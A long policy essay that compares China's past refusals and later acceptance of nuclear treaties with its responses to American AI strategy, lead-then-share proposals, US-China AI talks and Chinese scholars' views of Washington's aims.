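China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The Chinese government said that day that it had built the weapon to break the nuclear powers' monopoly and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. It promised never to use them first and again proposed a world summit.

The first step had changed, however. In 1963 Beijing had wanted all testing to stop. Now that it had a design to improve, it asked only that the nuclear powers, and countries about to join them, promise not to use their weapons. This promise would have required little of China but more of the United States, which relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to protect its allies. Beijing has kept to the idea, and in 2024 its Foreign Ministry suggested a treaty among the five recognised nuclear powers against using the weapons first.

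In the statement, China also explained why it expected to negotiate better with a bomb than without one. "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty", it said of the nuclear powers. Once their opponents had the bomb too, it argued, nuclear threats would lose much of their force and a complete ban would become more likely. The argument was convenient on the day of a test, but it also showed clearly that Beijing preferred to catch up first and bargain afterwards.

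### The rejection of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Beijing attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty even more fiercely. In June 1968, shortly before governments began to sign it, the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* called it a "thoroughly unequal treaty" in a commentary reprinted in English by Peking Review (1968). The commentary complained that the United States and the Soviet Union could build as many nuclear weapons as they liked, while other countries lost the right to make any and faced limits even on peaceful atomic energy. It quoted an old saying that magistrates may burn down houses but common people may not light a lamp. It also called the treaty part of a plot to encircle China by offering nuclear protection to India and other neighbours.

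China could have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its bombs, because the treaty counted any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. China had also tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. The treaty would have made it harder for India and Japan to get nuclear weapons, which China presumably wanted. Fear for its own programme therefore cannot explain China's refusal to join in the way it can explain its refusal of the 1963 test ban.

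China's arsenal was still far smaller than those of the superpowers. Mao had compared an arms race with them to "a beggar competing with a king over treasures", a remark quoted in China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026). Politics probably mattered more. China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution and on bad terms with both superpowers, and its leaders wanted to speak for poorer countries. The same issue of *Peking Review* celebrated student revolts from Rome to Tokyo. The Nationalists on Taiwan still held China's seat at the United Nations, so Beijing had no part in the negotiations.

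### Why China joined later

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it.

| Year | Proposal | What it would have cost China | Beijing's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | A test halt by the three nuclear powers | Nothing | Support |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Its first test, as planned | Refusal |
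| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Freedom to help others build bombs | Refusal |
| 1984 | Membership of the atomic agency | Little | Accession |
| 1992 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | The same as in 1968 | Accession |
| 1996 | Comprehensive test ban | Further tests, after more than 40 | Signature |

The two test bans are the best evidence that China refuses nuclear treaties while it is behind and joins them after catching up, because both restricted the same activity and Beijing's answer changed once it had finished most of its testing. China was still testing while the second ban was being negotiated. The Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996) announced a nuclear test on 8 June and also supported a comprehensive ban. When China declared a moratorium in July, it said it now had a capable nuclear force for self-defence. It still had far fewer weapons than the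 United States or Russia, so it had caught up only in the sense that it judged its own force sufficient.

Other countries' decisions complicate the pattern. France, which had tested its first bomb only in 1960, also refused the 1963 treaty, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty a few months after China. Neither Maoism nor a quarrel with Moscow can explain the French refusal. But Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* lists India, Israel, Pakistan and Brazil among the signatories, and all of them were further behind than China. France and China each had a young weapons programme that the treaty would have hampered.

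The split with Moscow explains some of China's anger in 1963 and the contrast with 1957. Beijing had accused the Soviet Union of betraying its own people and those of other socialist countries (CIA, 1963). But the split is hard to separate from the bomb. Sinha counted the Soviet failure to give China its own nuclear force among the main causes of the quarrel. If Khrushchev had kept his promise, China might have had a bomb by 1963 and less reason to object to the test ban.

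The change of leadership after Mao's death in 1976 explains the timing of the later decisions better than military progress does. China had a hydrogen bomb 17 years before it joined the atomic agency and 25 years before it joined the treaty. Deng Xiaoping and his successors wanted trade and a respected place in international organisations, while Mao had wanted to overturn the system those organisations served. Beijing had also held China's seat at the United Nations since 1971, so it could help write the rules.

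China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 partly because it wanted foreign reactors, and membership reassured the countries that sold them. The United States signed an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation with China the next year. This motive is less convincing for China's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, because work on a large French-supplied power station near Hong Kong had begun in 1987, before China joined the treaty.

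These explanations are reasonably compatible. Mao's successors joined for their own reasons, but they gave up little by doing so because Mao had already built the weapons.

### What this suggests about China's leaders today

Later Chinese leaders reversed the 1968 refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They have never signed the 1963 test ban, although China now abides by it, according to Atomic Archive. In 2023 Beijing was promoting the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Director-General of the Department of Arms*, although some Chinese writers now bring up its unequal terms when they discuss AI. Sun (2024), in *Remarks on Nuclear Disarmament*, still described the "complete prohibition and thorough destruction" of nuclear weapons as China's consistent position. Beijing used nearly the same words when it attacked the test ban in 1963.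 China has used this slogan both when refusing treaties and after joining them, so it is a poor guide to what China will sign.

How much a treaty would hold back China's own programme is a better guide. A limit on AI that applied just before Chinese developers reached an important capability would resemble the test ban of 1963, and Beijing would have a similar reason to refuse. The status a treaty offers China also matters. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a recognised nuclear power. It has never accepted the bargain offered to countries without nuclear weapons, which is the part of the treaty most like a lead-then-share proposal.

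China would therefore be more likely to accept an offer that treated it as one of the leading AI powers. Acceptance might still take a long time, since China turned down recognition as a nuclear power in 1968 and did not accept it until 1992.

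## The Chinese government's replies to American AI strategy

Washington has not offered Beijing a treaty on AI, so there is no Chinese answer to compare directly with the refusals of 1963 and 1968. Chinese officials have instead published their own proposals, complained about American restrictions, and taken part in a few talks. The proposals are the best place to start because the government chose what to ask for in them, while spokespeople at press briefings mostly answer journalists' questions.

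### China's proposals since 2023

China's Foreign Ministry published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in October 2023, a year after the United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips. The ministry opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to stop other countries from developing AI. It also opposed disrupting the supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a standard Chinese phrase for sanctions and similar restrictions. The initiative did not name the United States, but few other governments could do these things.

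The ministry wanted every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. Social systems became an issue a year later in the dispute over Amodei's entente strategy, since his coalition would consist of democracies. The ministry asked developers to keep AI under human control at all times and to build systems that people could review, monitor and trace. It supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI, but its proposals set no date by which any government had to stop any activity.

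The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, was more practical and milder. It contained a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" but did not attack exclusive groups or monopolies. Most of its thirteen points concerned computing power, data, standards and help for poorer countries, with the United Nations as the main channel. Its safety proposals included sharing information about threats and creating a way for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments. It mentioned human control only briefly, under the heading of "controllability". The plan also limited the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, an exception that an American official could have used to defend the chip controls.

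Premier Li Qiang was blunter when he opened the conference. According to TechCentral, he said that a few countries and companies held most of the key resources, and that monopoly and restrictions would turn AI into an "exclusive game". He also acknowledged that a shortage of chips was a major bottleneck, so China would have benefited greatly from the principle he was defending.

Li spoke only days after President Trump presented his AI Action Plan (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*), but his speech was probably not written in response to it. The Foreign Ministry had made much the same argument in 2023, and the Chinese government is unlikely to have written a thirteen-point plan in a few days. Trump's announcement probably just drew more attention to an existing complaint.

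In July 2026 Xi Jinping (2026) gave the conference's keynote speech himself. He urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, a diplomatic way of criticising export controls. He also said AI must always remain under human control and that governments should keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control".

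Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. But she doubts he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean by it. In Chinese policy, "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An American negotiator who heard a Chinese official call for controllable AI would need to ask which meaning the official intended.

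China's complaint about monopoly has hardly changed in three years. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (August 2026), Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, warned against a "law of the jungle" that let a few countries or companies monopolise AI resources. He also mentioned worries about models that could attack critical infrastructure. Chinese officials have talked more about safety as models have improved, but they still make the argument about access.

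### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most concrete proposal is a new international body, which Li announced in his 2025 speech, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founding members. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought the total to at least 34.

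Xi said in his speech that the organisation had already "come into being". But a signed treaty usually needs ratification, and it is unclear how many governments had ratified the agreement by late 2026 or how much work the organisation had begun. Xinhua's summary of the agreement lists broad aims, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and a promise to respect the United Nations Charter. It mentions no inspectors or limits on AI development.

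Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and access for 30 countries to an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* also proposed training and help with local uses of AI, but recipients would have to accept safety rules. Xi announced no such condition. If Indonesia can get training from Shanghai without promising anything, an American coalition that wants restraint in return will have less to bargain with.

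George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, sees the Shanghai organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, the American-led coalition for AI supply chains. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* quotes him as saying China will not let America have a monopoly on AI technology. But the organisation has so far promised cooperation and discussion rather than supplies, so the two bodies would do different work, and countries with little AI industry of their own may want both.

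### Replies to restrictions and accusations

Most Chinese statements about American AI policy concern things that the United States refuses to sell or accuses China of taking. In April 2026 Washington accused China of violating AI laboratories' intellectual property. American officials and companies have complained in particular about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. The Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the claims "utterly groundless" and told the United States to stop its "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

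This reply is little help in predicting how Beijing would treat an offer, because a government would deny an accusation of theft just as firmly whether or not it wanted an agreement with Washington.

Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, took a calmer tone in June. *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (Zhao, 2026) reports that a journalist asked about the view that the AI race had become a contest between China and the United States and could deepen the division into blocs. Mao answered that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). Her answer was close to the 2023 wording and did not commit China to anything.

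American and Chinese officials met privately in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI. The United States sent technical experts and senior security officials. *MAD problem* (The Economist, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that China sent political officials who would not discuss safety until Washington lifted its export controls on advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives a similar account and concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to close the gap in AI capability.

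Both accounts appear to come largely from the American side, and a Chinese participant might have described the meeting differently. From Beijing's point of view, Washington wanted help with the dangers of AI while trying to stop China from building it. Still, if the accounts are right, China would cooperate on safety only if the United States gave up its main means of staying ahead.

### The reply to Amodei's essay

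An official Chinese reply to a lead-then-share offer is hard to find, partly because only private Americans have made such offers. The closest thing to a reply came on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had written that slowing AI would eventually require cooperation with China, and had also asked the US government to keep advanced chips from China.

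China's Commerce Ministry responded to the second part by calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan takes the remark from the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, and notes that the ministry treated an executive's personal essay as White House policy. That was an exaggeration, since the Trump administration had quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in the year. But the ministry was right that Amodei wanted the United States to stay ahead, and Washington was already restricting chips.

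The Foreign Ministry replied the same day, after Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had also called for a slowdown. Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder good governance, and asked all parties to promote open and inclusive development. In the remarks published in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he did not say whether China would slow down on other terms.

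Neither statement rejects the lead-then-share bargain, because Amodei's essay did not propose it. He offered China no share of the benefits and no end to the chip controls. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic also called for tighter chip controls, so the September statements are a reasonable guide to how Beijing would view that paper, but a much poorer guide to how it would view an offer that included something it wanted.

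Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it considers AI a matter of sovereignty. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which quotes him, adds that Beijing had released its own updated framework for AI risks. Chinese officials could therefore agree that AI was dangerous and still reject letting Anthropic decide how fast it developed.

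Less than two weeks after these replies, Xi agreed in Washington to hold talks on AI. Similarly, the Soviet Union voted in December 1946 for a General Assembly resolution on international control, after Molotov had denounced the Baruch Plan in October. The resolution was easy to support because it did not settle whether disarmament or control would come first. The 2026 agreement was similarly easy to accept because it committed neither country to any limit on AI.

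### AI talks between Washington and Beijing

In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only substantive AI agreement between the two governments, and CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, says it took a year of "grinding diplomacy" to reach. The commitment was the same for both countries, and neither had to reveal anything, admit an inspector or give up a capability that it was known to want. The agreement shows that Beijing will accept a restraint on AI alongside a country that is ahead of it, but only one that requires very little of Beijing.

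Xi and Trump said they would work together on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. According to CNAS, China had raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks had followed by early May 2026.

They returned to the subject in Beijing later that month. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks one of the visit's three most important achievements. The newsletter aisafetychina wrote in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety.

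Bessent was less optimistic at a public event on 8 September, where he said "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. He was due to lead the American delegation to the talks, although reports conflicted on whether they would cover AI.

During Xi's state visit to the United States later in September, the two presidents agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The phrase "next round" suggests that some talks had already taken place. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also said that the two leaders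 had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence".

In November Mao Ning again called for international cooperation on governing AI and said Beijing was in contact with Washington about another possible summit, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue*. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect three days after the article appeared.

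Beijing agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel while the chip controls were still in force, so it had softened the position its officials reportedly took in Geneva, or had at least decided that talking was worthwhile before the controls ended. Agreeing to talk required little sacrifice, as it had for Moscow in December 1945. A better test will come if the Americans propose something that would slow Chinese developers down, or if the Chinese delegation again asks for chips first.

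### The reported offer of a pause

The Economist reported in May that Chinese diplomats had "floated the idea" of pausing AI development. A serious offer would be the most important item in the record and would contradict Bessent, but the magazine does not say which diplomats suggested it, when, or where. The Foreign Ministry's 2023 initiative, the 2025 action plan and Xi's 2026 speech do not mention a pause. The action plan instead calls for "bold experimentation" and faster construction of data centres.

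The magazine also reports that at an event at the US Capitol in late April, Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. Both men have some standing with the government, but neither was speaking as a diplomat. A diplomat might well have raised the same idea in private without authority to negotiate it.

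If a pause required every developer to stop improving its models at once, American companies would keep their lead, and China would have the same reason to object as it had to the 1963 test ban. If the pause only prohibited models more capable than the best existing ones, American companies would have to stop immediately, while Chinese companies could keep catching up for some months. This would restrict the United States more at first, as Gromyko's proposed ban on atomic weapons would have done, but it would eventually restrict China too.

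### How far the programme resembles Gromyko's

Gromyko's draft would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months and left the question of control until later. In its published proposals, China sets no deadline and does not ask American companies to delete models or stop training new ones. It asks the United States to sell more, share more and restrict less. Doing so would gradually reduce the American lead, but the United States would keep its models, its researchers and most of the world's advanced computing power.

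The position reported from Geneva is closer to Gromyko's. If Washington had lifted its export controls and the Chinese delegation had then refused any agreement on safety, China would have kept the chips it had already bought. The United States could have restored the controls, but not recovered the lost time. American officials had the same reason to hesitate as their predecessors did in 1946.

China shares more than the Soviet Union offered to. Chinese developers publish most of their models for anyone to download, while Gromyko's proposed exchange of atomic information would mainly have helped Soviet scientists. Publishing models also helps companies that are behind commercially, since free models attract users who might otherwise pay an American competitor. American officials consider this dangerous because criminals and terrorists can download the models too.

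China's published proposals contain little about inspection. The Foreign Ministry wants people to be able to review and trace AI systems, and wants governments to share information about risks, but it has not proposed that foreigners visit Chinese laboratories or data centres. It also stresses national sovereignty and decisions by consensus, which would let any government block a measure it disliked, as the veto would have let the Soviet Union do. On inspection, China's programme is closer to Gromyko's first draft than to the position Stalin approved in November 1946, which included special inspection bodies.

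The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody has asked China to accept inspectors in exchange for anything, and American companies have not invited Chinese inspectors. The Economist says that a formal agreement to share safety test results would probably need inspections, or reports to an international umpire on data-centre activity, and that this is a long way off.

Sharing test results would also raise a problem similar to that of the uranium survey in 1946. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told the magazine that it is hard to separate data for monitoring safety from information that helps a competitor build better AI. Some people in China already suspect that requests for safety data are a trick to get the country's technology. The magazine suggests that the two countries could agree on how to test models and keep the results to themselves. This would protect their secrets, but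 each would have to trust the other's account of what it had found.

China's programme has attracted far more support than Gromyko's. In December 1946 only Poland joined the Soviet Union in abstaining on the American plan. China can cite the signatories in Shanghai and a General Assembly resolution it promoted on helping countries build their AI capacity, which passed by consensus. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, calling the new organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Guterres also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, which is very close to Beijing's own complaint. Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership.

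But these governments have joined an organisation that offers help and requires little of them. They have not had to choose between the two countries or accept limits on their own AI, whereas the delegates of 1946 were voting on a plan to put the atomic industry under international control. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations have not been very successful. She thinks this offer is more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she believes it is gaining support.

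### A sincere programme or a bid for influence

One reason to think Beijing is sincere is that it has called for human control and a role for the United Nations since 2023, when Chinese models were further behind. It has also regulated its own companies, with rules for generative AI and a safety framework, and Sun says the government is speeding up work on AI legislation. Schaefer expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before Chinese companies release their models, and stricter rules on what they can release. These requirements would slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, which would be unnecessary if Beijing were addressing only foreign audiences.

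Ryan Fedasiuk, a former official in the Biden administration, takes the opposite view. He told The Economist that China's stated concerns about safety are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". The documents that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, published with its v4 model in April 2026 left out safeguards that are common in American laboratories. This may only mean that the company was short of time or money, or did not think its model was dangerous enough to need them, but it shows that the government had not yet made companies follow the standards its diplomats recommend to the world.

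American diplomats also complain that Beijing uses talks for political ends. In 2022, it broke off climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan. It could also break off the AI dialogue over an unrelated dispute.

Schaefer also sees a commercial motive. Poorer countries that cannot afford the best American models may come to depend on free Chinese ones, and an organisation in Shanghai would help spread them. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model on local data to avoid depending on Chinese ones. Beijing seems very unlikely to support that, although Xi said in Shanghai that AI should respect the uniqueness of different cultures.

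Both views can be right, because a government can fear losing control of AI and also notice that saying so wins it friends. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, argues that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, and have taken it more seriously as their models approach the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is opportunistic, but it fits China's record on nuclear testing, where Beijing became more willing to accept limits as it caught up. This evidence makes China's statements about safety more believable than they were in 2023. Its statements about equal access are harder to accept as a matter of principle, because China has had so much to gain from equal access.

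China may soon have to choose between safety and open access to its AI. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing could restrict foreign access to some of its open models, either because they are dangerous or to stop its technology from leaking abroad. If it did so for safety, it would be making a real sacrifice for a principle it has preached. It would also be withholding advanced AI from other countries in the name of security, which is what it accuses the United States of doing.

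## How Chinese scholars and media read American AI plans

Chinese scholars often explain at length what they think the United States wants from AI, but government spokespeople rarely do. The scholars write mostly about US government policy and seldom about the bargains that Amodei and other private Americans have proposed, so their work is better evidence of how they judge American motives than of how they would respond to a particular offer.

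### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), argue that comparing AI with nuclear technology leads to bad policy. Both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and a state research fund supported their work. Most of the people they disagree with are Western, including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants governments to control advanced AI much as they control nuclear technology. They also disagree with former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, who wrote in 2023 with political scientist Graham Allison that lessons from nuclear arms control could help prevent an AI arms race.

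Su and Jia think the first mistake is to call both AI and nuclear technology "disruptive" and assume that they must be alike. Each stood out from the other technologies of its time, but that does not mean they have much in common. Su and Jia think AI is closer to solar power. Scientists developed nuclear technology in secret laboratories for a few well-defined uses, whereas AI improves when people share it and becomes valuable when many industries adopt it.

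The dangers of nuclear technology and AI also differ. Nuclear regulators know what they are looking for but may not know where to find it. With AI, neither regulators nor developers can tell beforehand what will go wrong. Su and Jia call this "shared ignorance" and fear that nuclear-style controls would widen the gap between countries with and without AI while still missing the most serious risks.

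This argument fits ordinary AI better than the most advanced models, which need large numbers of scarce chips. Su and Jia acknowledge that large language models turned computing power into a bottleneck. A government can withhold chips, as it can withhold uranium, even if it cannot stop ideas from spreading.

The second mistake is to treat the United States and China like the two sides of the Cold War. The Soviet and American blocs barely traded with each other, while China and the United States share supply chains, and other countries now have more influence. Su and Jia worry that the comparison persuades both governments that they have to win, which makes cooperation harder. They also think American hawks use it deliberately to build support at home for a tougher policy towards China.

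Su and Jia's main example is the American chip rule of January 2025. They see a clear Cold War character in it, because it tries to isolate a rival by organising countries into blocs. They expected it to backfire, because a country under a blockade works faster on its own substitutes. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, though they concede its success may not mean China has broken through the American restrictions. They claim that DeepSeek's decision to publish its model openly shows the blockade is useless. This goes too far, because although anyone can download a published model, training a better one still takes chips.

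In one sentence of the article, Su and Jia warn that nuclear comparisons remind people how the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted latecomers, and so encourage states to hurry while the rules for AI are unfinished. A government that expects a treaty to freeze everyone's position has a reason to improve its own position first. A published lead-then-share proposal, in which one side plans to win first and negotiate afterwards, gives the follower plenty of warning. But Su and Jia were writing about states in general and did not say that China was hurrying for this reason.

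Americans have made similar objections to the nuclear comparison. Su and Jia list the political scientist Michael Horowitz among the scholars whose work on nuclear weapons inclines them towards the comparison. Yet Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argued in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that it raises false expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular uses of AI. A Chinese scholar can therefore reject the comparison without being suspicious of Washington. Su and Jia would presumably also object to using the Soviet refusal of 1946 to predict what China will do.

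### Chinese writing on the Baruch Plan

Su and Jia do not mention the Baruch Plan, and Chinese authors who discuss it are hard to find. Searches for its Chinese name, 巴鲁克计划, lead to translations of foreign texts. One is *The Baruch Plan for Control of Atomic Energy* (Baruch, 1946), a Chinese translation of Baruch's speech on the website of the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy. In their introduction, the American editors explain that Moscow opposed the plan because it required international inspection, but they leave out the Soviet complaint that the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage.

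The other is *是不扩散条约的先驱吗?* (Goldschmidt) ("A Forerunner of the Non-Proliferation Treaty?"), a translated article based on a 1985 talk by the French atomic official Bertrand Goldschmidt. He calls the failure of the talks a tragedy of mutual distrust and covers the dispute over when the United States would give up its weapons. Chinese readers could find a fairly balanced account of 1946 here, though it comes from a foreign official.

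This is weak evidence that Chinese scholars ignore the Baruch Plan, because the searches return mostly English pages and Chinese historians may well have discussed it in books and journals that are not online. Still, nothing suggests that Chinese officials would think of the plan when they heard an American AI offer. They would be more likely to think of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China stayed out of for 24 years and which Su and Jia brought up themselves.

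### What scholars think Washington wants

Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University in Shanghai write in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("The New Stage of China–US AI Competition under Trump 2.0", 2025) that Washington used to want to stay ahead and now wants to make the gap permanent. They attribute the change to China's progress. In their view, an ordinary lead was enough for the United States while Chinese models were a generation behind, but once the two countries' models were nearly level, Washington could feel secure only by stopping China from catching up at all.

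Lu and Cai say the restrictions have grown from a "small yard with a high fence" into a large yard with deep walls. By late September 2025 the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, covered 3,163 organisations worldwide, and a new rule extended it to companies at least half owned by those already on it. The article contains some mistakes, such as attributing a February 2024 procurement rule to the Trump administration when Biden was president. But its main claim has some support in American sources, since Anthropic openly wants a longer American lead.

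Lu and Cai's account of an American concession is more useful for judging how China might receive an offer. In April 2025 Washington blocked Nvidia from selling the H20, one of its less powerful chips, to China. In July it allowed the sales again, on condition that the US government received about 15% of the revenue and that the buyers' locations could be checked. Lu and Cai thought the United States was trying to take customers from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers while tracking the chips and making money from them. Di Dongsheng wrote in *China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay, that the Chinese government turned the chips down.

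A lead-then-share proposal would have a similar problem, because it would offer China useful American technology on American conditions and weaken the case for building a Chinese version. The reaction to the H20 shows that Chinese scholars can see even relaxed controls as a way of holding China back. The comparison is imperfect, since Nvidia was selling the chips and nobody asked China to limit its AI in return.

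Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026), in *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"), apply the same suspicion to American exports more broadly. They argue that earlier presidents treated AI as a tool for national development, while Trump treats it as a form of power for both the country and himself. In their view, he wants other countries to adopt complete American AI systems, from chips to software, because data centres built around those systems are hard to replace. They therefore do not regard his withdrawal of the January 2025 chip rule in May 2025 as a retreat. A country that adopts these systems would gain computing power and expertise but would depend on the United States and have little say over technical standards.

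On this view, sharing the benefits of AI is a way of keeping the lead. The criticism applies well to O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, in which the leader could cut off a recipient's access. It applies less to offers made to China, because China has its own models and could use American ones without depending on them entirely.

Cai Cuihong and Wang also cite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in March 2026 as evidence that Trump puts power ahead of safety. The company refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. A reader who agrees with Cai and Wang would have little reason to rely on a promise from Amodei, since Washington could overrule him.

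Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, was more measured in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn. She said that the last three American administrations had all regarded China as their most important competitor in AI, and that Americans disagreed only about how to compete. If she is right, Beijing has little to gain by waiting for a friendlier president.

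She also disagreed with the common Chinese claim that American pressure makes China stronger. Restrictions first raise costs, she said, and then encourage substitutes, which may lead to a real advance only after a long time. If Chinese companies merely duplicate one another's work or produce inferior substitutes, the gap could become permanent. Her argument makes refusing an American deal look riskier for China than Su and Jia's argument about blockades suggests.

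Di, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, is more confident. He compares American AI developers to Daoists seeking immortality. He says they hope that a model will suddenly surpass the world's experts and win the contest with China, and fear that China might build such a model first. He doubts that this will ever happen and expects the AI boom to end in a crash. He also thinks American sanctions were so badly designed that they created a separate Chinese chip industry, which could go on the offensive within five years.

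Someone who believes this would have no reason to accept Aschenbrenner's bargain, which depends on China realising that superintelligence has made its position hopeless. But Di wrote in September 2025, when it was easier to dismiss the most ambitious American predictions. By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that could find software flaws and combine them into a complete attack with only simple guidance, as Cai Cuihong and Wang note. Chinese scholars may now take the possibility of superintelligence more seriously than Di did.

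The mildest criticism comes from *Beyond the AI race* (2026), an August commentary in China Daily by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University. She describes two visions of AI. In one, governments treat it as a strategic asset and use export controls and alliances to decide who gets it. In the other, countries share it widely as a public good. She clearly associates the first with the United States and the second with China, but she attributes American policy to worry about losing an advantage and does not accuse Washington of wanting to dominate.

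### What cooperation they think possible

Di wants China to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary. He proposes no cooperation with Washington. He argues that whoever serves the more than six billion people outside China and the United States will have more data and income, and will improve faster. Cai Cuihong and Wang also look mainly to developing countries. Su and Jia prefer arrangements that include many governments, companies and experts, because they think a nuclear-style deal between two great powers would leave everyone else out.

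Lu and Cai expected very little from the two governments under Trump but thought minimal cooperation on safety was still possible. They suggested that the two countries limit autonomous weapons, deepfakes and AI-assisted attacks, develop compatible ways of testing models, and create an emergency channel based on the Cold War hotlines. They also had some hope for universities and companies, whose research ties had survived Trump's first term. About a year after their article appeared, Xi and Trump agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, though there is no sign that the article influenced them.

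In her interview, Cai Cuihong made the most detailed suggestions. Her first priority was to stop AI from causing military mistakes, especially by keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. She also thought the two countries could develop common methods for checking whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build or whether AI agents depart from their instructions. They could tell each other about serious accidents and agree not to use AI to attack hospitals or power grids. Xiao made similar suggestions, including talks on safety standards and better communication in a crisis.

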